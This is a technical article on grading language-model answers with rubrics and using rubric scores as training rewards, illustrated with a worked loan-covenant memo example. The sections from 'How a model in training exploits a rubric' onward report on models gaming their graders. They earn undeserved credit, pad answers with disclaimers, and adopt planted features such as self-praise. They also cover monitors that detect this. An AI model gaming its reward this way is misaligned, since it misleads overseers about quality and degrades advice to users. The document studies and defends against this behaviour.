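In November 2025, the best scores on PRBench's hard sets were 0.39 for finance and 0.37 for law, compared with 0.51 and 0.50 on the full sets. The hard sets contain the tasks on which the 20 tested models had the lowest average scores, so the low scores are partly due to how the tasks were selected.

Scale has since added newer models to its public leaderboard for law, Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*. The scores below are from that leaderboard as of October 2026. They are almost certainly for the full legal set, because GPT-5 Pro's 49.9% on the leaderboard matches the 0.50 for that set.

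| Model | Score on legal tasks |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52.6% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 49.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.6% |

The best score has risen by about 12 percentage points in under a year, but without Meta's Muse Spark models the rise would be only about 3 points. GPT-6 Astra does no better than GPT-5, which is more than a year older. Either the newer model gives no better legal advice, or it has improved in ways that these rubrics don't measure. The lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH* show that the second explanation is possible, and asking lawyers to compare the two models' answers directly would help show which is right. The rise in the best score is also hard to interpret because all 1,100 tasks and their rubrics are public and could end up in training data. Scale kept a private set of tasks to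 check for this.

There are fewer recent results for finance. *PoTRE* (2026), which combines several agents running on a DeepSeek model, scored 0.35 on the hard finance set, above the best single agent's 0.31 but below the 0.39 from 2025. *FrontierFinance* (2026), an investment research benchmark with expert-written rubrics, found that systems have a lot of room to improve, especially in screening many companies and in research on the wider economy. The tools available to a system affected its results as much as the underlying model did.

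Even if a score of 0.37 is accurate, it is hard to interpret without knowing what a good lawyer would score on the same tasks. People may also be unable to get a perfect score, as the low scores for physicians' own HealthBench answers suggest.

Nearly equal averages can also hide differences between kinds of work. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compared Thomson Reuters' own model with Claude Opus 4.8 on ten legal benchmarks. The Thomson model averaged 78.4 and Claude 78.3, but the Thomson model did better on questions from real users (89.2 against 85.4) and worse on understanding contracts (71.0 against 74.4). The company was testing its own product, and the averages mix several kinds of benchmark, so this isn't a clean test of rubrics.

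In OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks in many fields including law, experts in each occupation choose between a model's work and a human professional's without knowing which is which. A model that wins half the time is, in the experts' opinion, about as good as the professional, which is much easier to understand than a figure like 0.37. But the result depends on which professional did the work, and graders who respond to length as the lawyers did could favour the longer document.

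## Training models on rubric scores

The graders in the previous sections judged finished answers without changing the models. A bank that wanted a model to write better memos about Tarn could use the rubric scores as rewards to update the model after each round of grading.

### One training step

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Like the training on the three Marlow memos, it makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

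Suppose the model writes three memos about Tarn's debt cap. With the credit officer's weights, a perfect memo earns 33 points.

| Memo | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers everything except the 15 days | 27 | 0.82 | +1.22 |
| Reports the breach, rejects the add-back and advises calling the lender, but gives no ratio or cure period | 18 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Gives the 4.5 ratio and stops | 9 | 0.27 | −1.22 |

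The average reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the best memo's advantage is (0.82 − 0.55) / 0.22, or about 1.22.

The algorithm applies that advantage to every token in the memo (a token is a word or part of a word). For each token it calculates r, the new probability divided by the old one, and tries to increase this quantity:

min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

A is the memo's advantage, and clipping keeps r within a narrow range, for example 0.8 to 1.2. For the best memo, making a token 20% more likely raises the quantity from 1.22 to 1.46. Making it 50% more likely still gives 1.46, so increases beyond 20% bring no further gain. This limits how much three memos can change the model.

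The middle memo has an advantage of 0, so it doesn't affect the update, although in a stronger group its advantage would be negative. The update weights every token in a memo by the same advantage. If the best memo contained a rambling paragraph about Tarn's history, the step would make rambling more likely too. This effect should cancel out over thousands of steps if rambling appears about equally often in good and bad memos.

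Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a grader's mistakes. Suppose all three memos deserve 27 points, but the grader wrongly fails one of them on C5, the advice to tell the lender. The scores are then 27, 27 and 24, and the advantages are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. This single error on a 3-point criterion pushes the model away from a good memo more strongly than it was pushed away from the memo containing only the ratio in the earlier group.

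Real training steps are much bigger. Zhou and colleagues used 64 prompts per step, 8 answers per prompt and an average of 11.5 criteria per rubric, so each step took 5,888 grading calls. Writing the answers took 40 seconds, grading them 60, and updating the model 15. Five passes through their 4,500 medical prompts would mean grading 180,000 answers. Human grading would cost almost $3 million at $16 per judgement, the cost of attorneys' time in *JUDGMENTBENCH*.

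### A rubric against a single overall score

The obvious alternative to a rubric is a grader that gives each answer one score. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI compared the two in July 2025. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and another 20,000 science prompts from existing sets of reasoning questions. Language models, rather than experts, wrote the rubrics from reference answers that came with the questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones.

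The models added much that was not in the reference answers. One chemistry question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and its one-sentence reference answer names ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria, but only one checks that fact. Two of the others cover the principle that "like dissolves like" and how additives change solubility.

The model in training was Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The researchers tried five kinds of reward:

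- one score from 1 to 10, with no other guidance
- one score from 1 to 10 for how well the answer compares with the reference answer
- four generic criteria, the same for every prompt
- a weighted sum of criteria written for the prompt
- one score from 1 to 10, given with the prompt's rubric in view

The last of these did best overall. Compared with the unguided score, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. These gains are relative, so 31% could mean a rise from 24 to 31 points. The generic criteria did worse than those written for each prompt, and Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria missing what each question requires.

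It is less clear why a single score given with the rubric in view beat the weighted sum. Part of the reason may be how the weighted sum handles pitfalls, the criteria for common mistakes. It adds points when an answer meets a pitfall criterion, as if the criterion described avoiding the mistake. But the model writing the medical rubrics had instructions to begin every pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which describes making the mistake. Pitfalls account for 13% of the medical criteria. If the program followed the published weights, it probably rewarded some of the errors it was supposed to discourage. A grader giving one score could tell from the label "Pitfall" what the criterion meant.

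In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from the rubric itself. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One score, no guidance | 23.9% |
| One score, compared with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on the reference answer | 35.9% |

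Showing the grader a good answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the last, so a team that already has reference answers could get about two thirds of the benefit without a rubric. The rubric adds another 4 points, and physician-written rubrics did about as well as model-written ones.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly would score well whether or not its medical advice had improved. The GPQA result mostly avoids this problem because multiple-choice questions have right answers. However, the researchers had selected the science prompts to match GPQA's subjects.

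### Copying good answers instead

If an expert has already written a good answer, a simpler approach is to train the model to copy it. Gunjal and colleagues tried this with HealthBench's expert answers, and the resulting model scored 20.4%, lower than any of the four in the table.

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, got a much worse result in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-32B to copy HealthBench's ideal answers, and its score on the benchmark's 1,000 hardest questions fell from 19.9% to 0.04%. A model that had only learned to write like a physician should have scored higher, since physicians' answers earned about 37% of the points on a different HealthBench sample in Dhole and Agichtein's experiment, even with a small grader. The training probably damaged the model in some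 other way.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to copy answers from GPT-4.1, which raised its score on 500 HealthBench questions from 23.4 to 38.3. Training on rubric scores alone raised it to 52.0. On a writing benchmark, copying did better, scoring 62.8 against 53.7 for rubric training. Copying first and then training on rubric scores beat either method alone on both benchmarks, with 55.5 on HealthBench and 66.7 on writing.

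How much a student gains from copying a teacher depends on how much better the teacher is. GPT-4.1 scored 47.9 on the same HealthBench questions. Qwen3-30B, a stronger student, started at 46.9 and fell to 43.8 after copying GPT-4.1's answers, but rubric training raised its score to 53.3. Rubric training can make a model better than the best available teacher because an answer only has to be better than the model's other attempts to earn a positive advantage.

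### When no answer in the group is good

Rubric training is limited because the model can learn only from the answers it writes. If the model accepts the add-back in every Tarn memo in a group, no memo earns the points for rejecting it, and that training step can't teach the model to reject it.

Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by showing the model part of the rubric while it writes. In a group of eight answers, the model sees every criterion for the first, none for the last, and some for the others. With Tarn's six criteria, it would see 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of them across the eight memos. The grader still marks every memo against the whole rubric. If the model sees "States that the loan agreement does not allow the $5 million add-back" while writing a memo, the memo will probably say so, which gives the group at least one good example.

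Users don't usually attach a rubric to their requests, so the model has to learn to write without one. Zhou and colleagues therefore stopped showing it the rubric criteria about a fifth of the way through training. Showing the criteria throughout training worked much worse.

They also calculated each update as if the model had seen only the request. The algorithm computes how likely the model would be to write the memo without hints, then raises that probability. In theory, the calculation should account for the hints the model saw, but the version that did so scored 44.8 on HealthBench, against 56.4 for the simpler one.

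The rubrics came from two kinds of author. Physicians had written the HealthBench criteria, and GPT-4.1 wrote the ones for creative writing, instruction following and science. On the 500 held-out HealthBench questions, the results were:

| Model | Before training | Rubric rewards only | Rubric rewards and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.4 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 40.2 | 49.6 | 56.5 |
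| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 46.9 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

Rubric rewards alone accounted for 28.6 of the 33 points the weakest model gained, but only 6.4 of the 14.2 points the strongest gained, so the hints mattered more for the strongest model. This fits the idea that a better model has already found most of the good answers it can reach without help.

Zhou and colleagues also trained on deliberately damaged physician rubrics. Reversing the sign of every weight lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score to 4.3, so the training follows the criteria even when they are bad. The model still scored 43.2 without hints when half of the criteria were removed at random, which is about 69% of the gain from the full rubrics. This suggests that incomplete rubrics are still worth using for a team paying experts by the hour.

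### Letting the model grade itself

Grading is often the slowest part of a training step, and a separate grader needs its own hardware. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-32B grade its own answers, which avoided the extra hardware and cut grading time roughly in half. The physician-written criteria came from the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the hard set. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, then graded them on each criterion separately.

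A model could easily grade its own answers too generously. Before training, Qwen3-32B gave its own answers to the hard questions 28.8%, while GPT-4.1 gave the same answers 14.7%. Generous grading matters less in GRPO than in a benchmark, because raising all four answers' scores equally has no effect once the algorithm subtracts their average. Generosity towards a particular kind of answer would still do harm.

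With GPT-4.1 as the final grader, Ye and colleagues' results on the hard questions were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 14.7% |
| After training with a separate, unchanging copy as grader | 44.6% |
| After training with itself as grader | 50.0% |
| o3 | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 46.2% |

The self-grading model beat the one with a fixed grader, and each of its training steps took 25% to 35% less time on half as many processors. Its agreement with physicians did not fall during training, although the reward was not designed to preserve it.

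Its answers also grew steadily longer until they reached the limit of 6,144 tokens. Scores for completeness rose and scores for communication quality fell, as answers became less concise and harder to read. The score kept rising after the answers stopped growing, so length doesn't fully explain the increase.

The choice of grader greatly affects how well the trained model scores, but a grader's agreement with experts only roughly predicts that score. Zhou and colleagues compared five graders with expert marks on 940 criteria, then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each one. Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-120B both had a kappa of 0.74, but the models trained with them scored 48.9 and 56.6, respectively. The weakest grader, with a kappa of 0.58, still produced a model that scored 45.3, almost double the starting score.

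Weak graders may also gain the most from having a rubric. When Gunjal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter grader, the trained model scored 26.7% if the grader saw the rubric and 22.0% if it didn't. With a 14-billion-parameter grader, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%. The gain doesn't shrink steadily as the grader gets bigger, so some of these differences are probably noise.

### Training on pairs of answers

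A team can also do all of its grading before training starts. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two answers to each of 130,000 instructions people had given to chatbots. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote a checklist for each instruction and graded both answers against it. The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the smaller model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

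No expert wrote these criteria. Four small models answered each instruction, and the large model was then asked to list every way those answers could fail. A model trained on the resulting checklists satisfied all the requirements on 75.3% of FollowBench's instructions, compared with 72.8% for a model trained on checklists written from the instruction alone. The two did equally well on InFoBench. This supports the advice that rubric writers read weak answers before writing criteria.

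The grader scored each criterion from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. For criteria that code can check exactly, such as whether a word appears, they included a short program's result in the average. Grading took 92 hours on eight processors, and training took about three hours.

The table compares the result with two alternatives. In one, the same large model gave each answer an overall score without a checklist. In the other, the scores came from Skywork, a reward model trained to predict which answer people prefer.

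| Benchmark | Before | Checklists | Overall score | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks, and training on an overall score made it slightly worse on each. The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows explicit requirements, which is what a checklist contains. Skywork did better on the last two, which measure general chat by comparing answers with GPT-4's. These results support the paper's title for following instructions but not for chat.

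### A small run with expert criteria

Rao and Callison-Burch used their *Autorubric* software to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, an instruction-following benchmark with about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt. Grading with Gemini 3 Flash cost about $12, making this the cheapest experiment here.

The researchers tested the model on 81 held-out prompts after every five training steps. The best of the ten checkpoints, at step 25, scored 0.795, up from 0.756 before training. They used the same prompts to choose this checkpoint and to report its score, so the gain is partly the result of picking a checkpoint that scored well by chance. Their statistics imply a standard error of about 0.017 for the gain. If training had done nothing and the ten checkpoints' errors were independent, the best one would still have scored about 0.026 higher than the starting model on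 average. The real bias is probably smaller, because all ten share the same prompts and starting score.

Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledged this problem. They also generated new answers from both models and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, which showed a gain of 0.023 that could easily be due to chance. Style, phrasing and formatting improved most, while some criteria about content didn't improve. The answers became a third shorter, unlike those of Ye and colleagues' model, so rubric training doesn't always make answers longer.

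### What developers have disclosed

These experiments show what rubric rewards can do to models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. They say much less about the products people use. A few developers have disclosed that they train with rubrics:

| Model | What other researchers report about its training |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | The model compares pairs of answers against a limited set of rubrics |
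| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rubrics served as reward signals |
| Baichuan-M2, a medical model | Rubric rewards for medical consultation |

The description of Kimi K2 comes from Ye and colleagues, and the other two from Zhou and colleagues, who also list Kimi K2. "A limited set" suggests, but does not confirm, that the criteria were general ones shared by many prompts rather than written by experts for each task. It is unclear from these descriptions how much of a model's ability comes from rubrics, or who wrote the rubrics.

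Huang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), which Ye and colleagues cite as an example of generating rubrics with language models, produced a model called Rubicon-Preview. In outside tests by Zhou and colleagues, it scored 50.8 on the 500 HealthBench questions, a little above GPT-4.1's 47.9 and well below o3's 59.8.

Researchers at Scale AI, Ant Group and the carmaker Li Auto worked on papers cited above, but a published experiment doesn't show that a company trains its own products the same way.

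Benchmark scores are no better as evidence that OpenAI trained on criteria like HealthBench's. GPT-5 scored 46.2% on the hard HealthBench questions, far above o3's 32%. Such training could explain the gap, since Ye and colleagues' experiment shows that 4,000 conversations could produce an even bigger jump. But a generally better model would also score higher, and the score alone can't show which explanation is right.

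### Whether the gains are general

Ye and colleagues' model scored higher than GPT-5 on HealthBench after training on other conversations from that benchmark. The same group of physicians wrote the criteria for both sets of conversations, and HealthBench reuses some criteria across conversations, so the model had already trained on some of the criteria used to test it.

Comparing models on HealthBench alone can be misleading. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct had the highest HealthBench score, with 61.1 on the held-out questions against 59.8 for o3. But it scored lower than o3 on two other medical benchmarks, with 73.2 against 78.9 on LLMEval-Med and 84.8 against 96.0 on the MedQA exam questions.

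A better test is to train a model on one subject and evaluate it on the others. Zhou and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training it only on the medical prompts and their physician-written rubrics.

| Test | Grading | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 500 held-out questions | Model grader | 23.4 | 56.4 |
| LLMEval-Med | Model grader | 48.0 | 65.3 |
| WritingBench | Model grader | 45.2 | 55.8 |
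| Creative Writing | Model grader | 37.4 | 35.1 |
| MedQA | Multiple choice | 61.8 | 63.5 |
| MedMCQA | Multiple choice | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| IFEval | Program | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| IFBench | Program | 26.8 | 27.2 |

The large gains are all on tests where a language model grades long answers. On tests where there is a fixed answer or a program checks the response, scores barely changed or fell slightly. One explanation is that the model learned to use what it already knew, for example by asking about symptoms or saying when to go to hospital. Another is that it learned to write answers that model graders score highly, which would also explain why medical training raised its writing score by 10 points.

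The multiple-choice results don't show which of these explanations is right. Reversing every rubric weight made the model's HealthBench answers terrible, but its MedQA score stayed at 61.2, so that score probably wouldn't reflect better advice either. LLMEval-Med is more informative, because its score fell to 38.2 with the reversed weights and rose from 48.0 to 65.3 with the real ones. Its questions and grading differ from HealthBench's, so this rise is the best evidence that the model learned something about medical answers in general.

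The gains may also be smaller for better models. Rubric rewards alone added 28.6 points for a model that started at 23.4 but only 6.4 for one that started at 46.9, and today's leading models start far above both.

All the open-ended scores in these studies come from model graders. A stronger test would be to have physicians choose between the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing a rubric. The answers would need to be similar in length, because the lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH* often chose the longer answer, and Ye and colleagues' model wrote as much as the limit allowed.

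## How a model in training exploits a rubric

A model can earn an undeserved reward when the grader credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. If a Tarn memo only says "act quickly", a careless grader might still give it the 6 points for stating the 15 days. A model can also earn one when the grader marks every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something important. A better grader reduces the first problem but not the second.

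Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured both faults in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics that language models wrote. For each subject, they trained once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept everything else the same.

### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

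Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers again with the same rubrics. Their grades did not affect training. These grades are not fully reliable, since each model's macro F1 against medical and science experts was only about 0.80.

The exploitation rate is measured every 25 training steps. It is the share of weight that all three panel members reject among the criteria the training grader has newly marked as met since the last check. Suppose the grader newly credits a Tarn memo with C1 (9 points), C3 (6) and C4 (5). If all three panel members reject C3 but only one rejects C4, the exploitation rate is 6/20, or 30%. C4 doesn't count because the panel is split, so the rate probably understates the problem.

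| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The 65% rate covers only the latest gains, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the model's total score was false. Mistakes naturally make up a larger share of new gains as a model runs out of real improvements, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the rate didn't climb under the strong grader. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were no better protected. Under the weak grader, their rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

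An ordinary check against experts would have made the two graders look more alike. On a separate set of medical answers, the weak grader's macro F1 against experts was 0.763 and the strong grader's was 0.802.

The false credits hurt the medical model's HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader. When trained with the weak grader, the model rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its gain, but these scores imply about a fifth. When trained with the strong grader, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

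### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and both sides' explanations, then wrote a sentence on why the training grader was wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into types. The Tarn examples below are invented.

| Type | Share | Tarn example |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the ratio and the reason the add-back doesn't count, and the memo gives only the ratio |
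| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | The memo says "act before the cure period ends" and gets credit for stating 15 days |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | The memo says "the debt cap needs attention" and gets credit for concluding that Tarn is in breach |

In most of the compound cases, the answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The grading prompt already told the grader to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so a firmer instruction probably won't solve this. Splitting the criterion should help more. The prompt made an exception for lists introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item was enough, so a rubric writer who wants every item has to avoid those words.

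The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same for both graders, both subjects and all stages of training. Splitting criteria also doesn't stop a grader from filling in what the writer probably meant. Criteria with a specific figure, like C1's ratio of 4.5, leave the grader less to fill in.

### Full marks for bad advice

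Suppose the grader makes no mistakes and the model submits this memo:

> Tarn's debt is 4.5 times its EBITDA, which breaches the cap. The agreement doesn't allow the $5 million add-back. Tarn has 15 days to cure the breach. Tarn should tell the lender before signing the certificate, then repay $5 million of debt to cure it.

The memo meets C1 to C5 and avoids C6, so it scores 33/33. But repaying $5 million leaves debt of $175 million, or 4.4 times EBITDA. Tarn would need to repay $20 million to get down to 4.0. If a director followed the memo, Tarn would still be in breach when the 15 days ran out.

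The credit officer could add a negative criterion worth −10 points for this mistake. The memo would then score 23/33 = 0.70, still above the 0.67 for Answer A, which gives no false remedy. She also can't list every other remedy that wouldn't work. For a model in training, an extra sentence may earn points and loses them only if it contains a mistake the rubric penalizes, so adding more is usually worth trying.

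To see whether this happens in practice, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the model trained under the strong grader. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three graders preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

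| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible reason is that about 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add those to almost any medical answer.

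Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more factual claims. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The model probably made more false claims because it made more claims overall, not because it became more careless with each one.

However, the prompt for the ratings without rubrics favored short, accurate answers. It told the graders to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The graders also rated conciseness. A trained model that writes nearly three times as much will do badly under those instructions. No physicians compared the answers, and the lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH* tended to prefer longer ones. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss because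 all three graders found it.

The effect was smaller on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and 22.5% of the weight is on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The overall rating there fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. But the model had trained on the model-written rubrics, so this result doesn't show what training on the physicians' criteria would have done.

### Warning signs during training

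The training reward was highest at or very near the end of all four main runs, even when the panel's score had already peaked and begun to fall, so the decline could not be detected from the reward alone.

A team can instead have a stronger grader check a sample of answers during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, did this every 20 steps while training Qwen3-8B on medical prompts. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, checked answers to the hard HealthBench questions. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. This growth matters more than the gap's size, because a grader that was always too generous by the same amount would produce a constant gap.

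Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second grader, the self-internalization gap. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The team then calculates the log-probability of each token in those answers for the same model with and without the rubric. A log-probability of 0 means certain, and lower numbers mean less likely. If a Tarn memo averages −0.5 per token with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near 0 means the model would write much the same memo without seeing the rubric.

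Within each run, this gap rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. A team can therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, though the benefit is modest. Across the three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak gave up at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training reward was highest. The gap measures how closely the model imitates answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits, and the memo recommending a $5 million repayment would look like progress.

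Warning signs of reward hacking are hard to test when nobody knows exactly when the hacking began, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (June 2026) induced it deliberately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with a normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a planted feature (certain words, a particular layout, a blessing or self-praise). Because they knew when the bonus applied, they could track the rubric score separately.

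The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. On HealthBench, normal training raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The hacking began between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when, early in training, the planted feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones. This was true of blessings in medical answers, which the model began exploiting at step 68. Self-praise was much rarer in good medical answers than in bad ones, and the model didn't exploit it until step 460. With only six runs, this pattern is suggestive at best.

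The researchers then built an agent that reads the training logs and compares early answers with late ones, without knowing which feature they had planted. The best version's estimate of where the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each step on its own missed three of the six cases. Self-praise such as "a thorough analysis" looks harmless in one memo, and the problem is visible only when nearly every memo includes it. All six runs contained hacking, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also doesn't fix the hacking it detects.

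### Stronger graders and random criteria

Using a stronger grader is the most direct fix. It cut the exploitation rate in medicine from as much as 65% to about 20%. In separate ratings made without the rubrics, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But between 15% and 28% of new credits were still wrong, and even the strongest grader available can't penalise a bad remedy that the rubric doesn't mention. The extra cost may be smaller than it seems, because GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical marks and 90.8% of science marks, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with it.

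Rubric Dropout keeps the cheap grader but removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each step. It drops the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, so the scores remain comparable. This is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, from earning reward every time. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model when about half of the criteria were dropped. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

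| Test | Late score, no dropout | Late score, dropout | Best score during the run without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, hard questions | 28.2% | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| ResearchQA (science) | 50.4% | 57.4% | 67.5% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a better model than training to the end with dropout, so dropout is most useful when a team can't tell when the peak has passed. Dropping 60% of the criteria left the model slightly worse than dropping none. In medicine, the gap between the two graders was still 38.4 points with dropout, compared with 40.3 without it.

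Yang, Guo and colleagues ran most settings only once, and a repeated run gives reason for caution. The largest medical gain they report came from the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2% in its first run with dropout and 23.2% without it. A second dropout run with the same settings scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout.

Overlapping criteria weaken dropout too. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant that groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the 8-billion-parameter model.

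Randomly removing criteria is riskier when an expert rubric is short. Suppose a training step keeps only three of Tarn's six criteria, C3, C4 and C5, and these three are worth 14 points together. Answer B, which says that Tarn complies, earns 9 points and scores 0.64. Answer A, which correctly reports the breach, earns 3 and scores 0.21. Other steps would keep criteria that favor Answer A. The medical training rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, so one unlucky selection mattered less. Exempting the most important criteria from removal would be an obvious safeguard, but Yang, Guo and colleagues list it among the variants they didn't test.

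### Attacking the rubric before training

A team can also look for gaps before training begins. The method in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, published in October 2026, has language models attack and repair each rubric in turn:

1. One model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while containing a serious defect.
2. The grader checks that the answer really gets full marks, and another model confirms the defect.
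3. A third model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds. The memo with the $5 million repayment would be a successful attack on Tarn's rubric, and the repair might be to add the criterion "States that Tarn must repay at least $20 million if it cures the breach by repaying debt".

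On nine sets of answer pairs with a known better answer, the repaired rubrics gave the better one the higher score 77.09% of the time, counting ties as half. The best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*, reached 73.97%, and rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt reached 70.11%. Accuracy for the repaired rubrics fell to 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer.

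The researchers then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 chat prompts, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The study didn't measure an exploitation rate, so the evidence that the repaired rubrics reduce hacking is indirect. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the rival method won slightly more often on one chat benchmark (39.99% against 39.64%), but less often after the benchmark corrected for length (31.89% against 33.64%). This suggests that some of the rival's wins came from longer answers.

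The repair also covers only exploits that the attacking model finds, and a model in training tries far more answers than the attacker can in seven rounds. Errors by the model that confirms defects carry over into the rubric. If that model misses that 175/40 is more than 4.0, the bad memo never counts as an attack and Tarn's rubric stays as it was. The grader used in training can still misapply a well-written criterion.

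### Changing the reward during training

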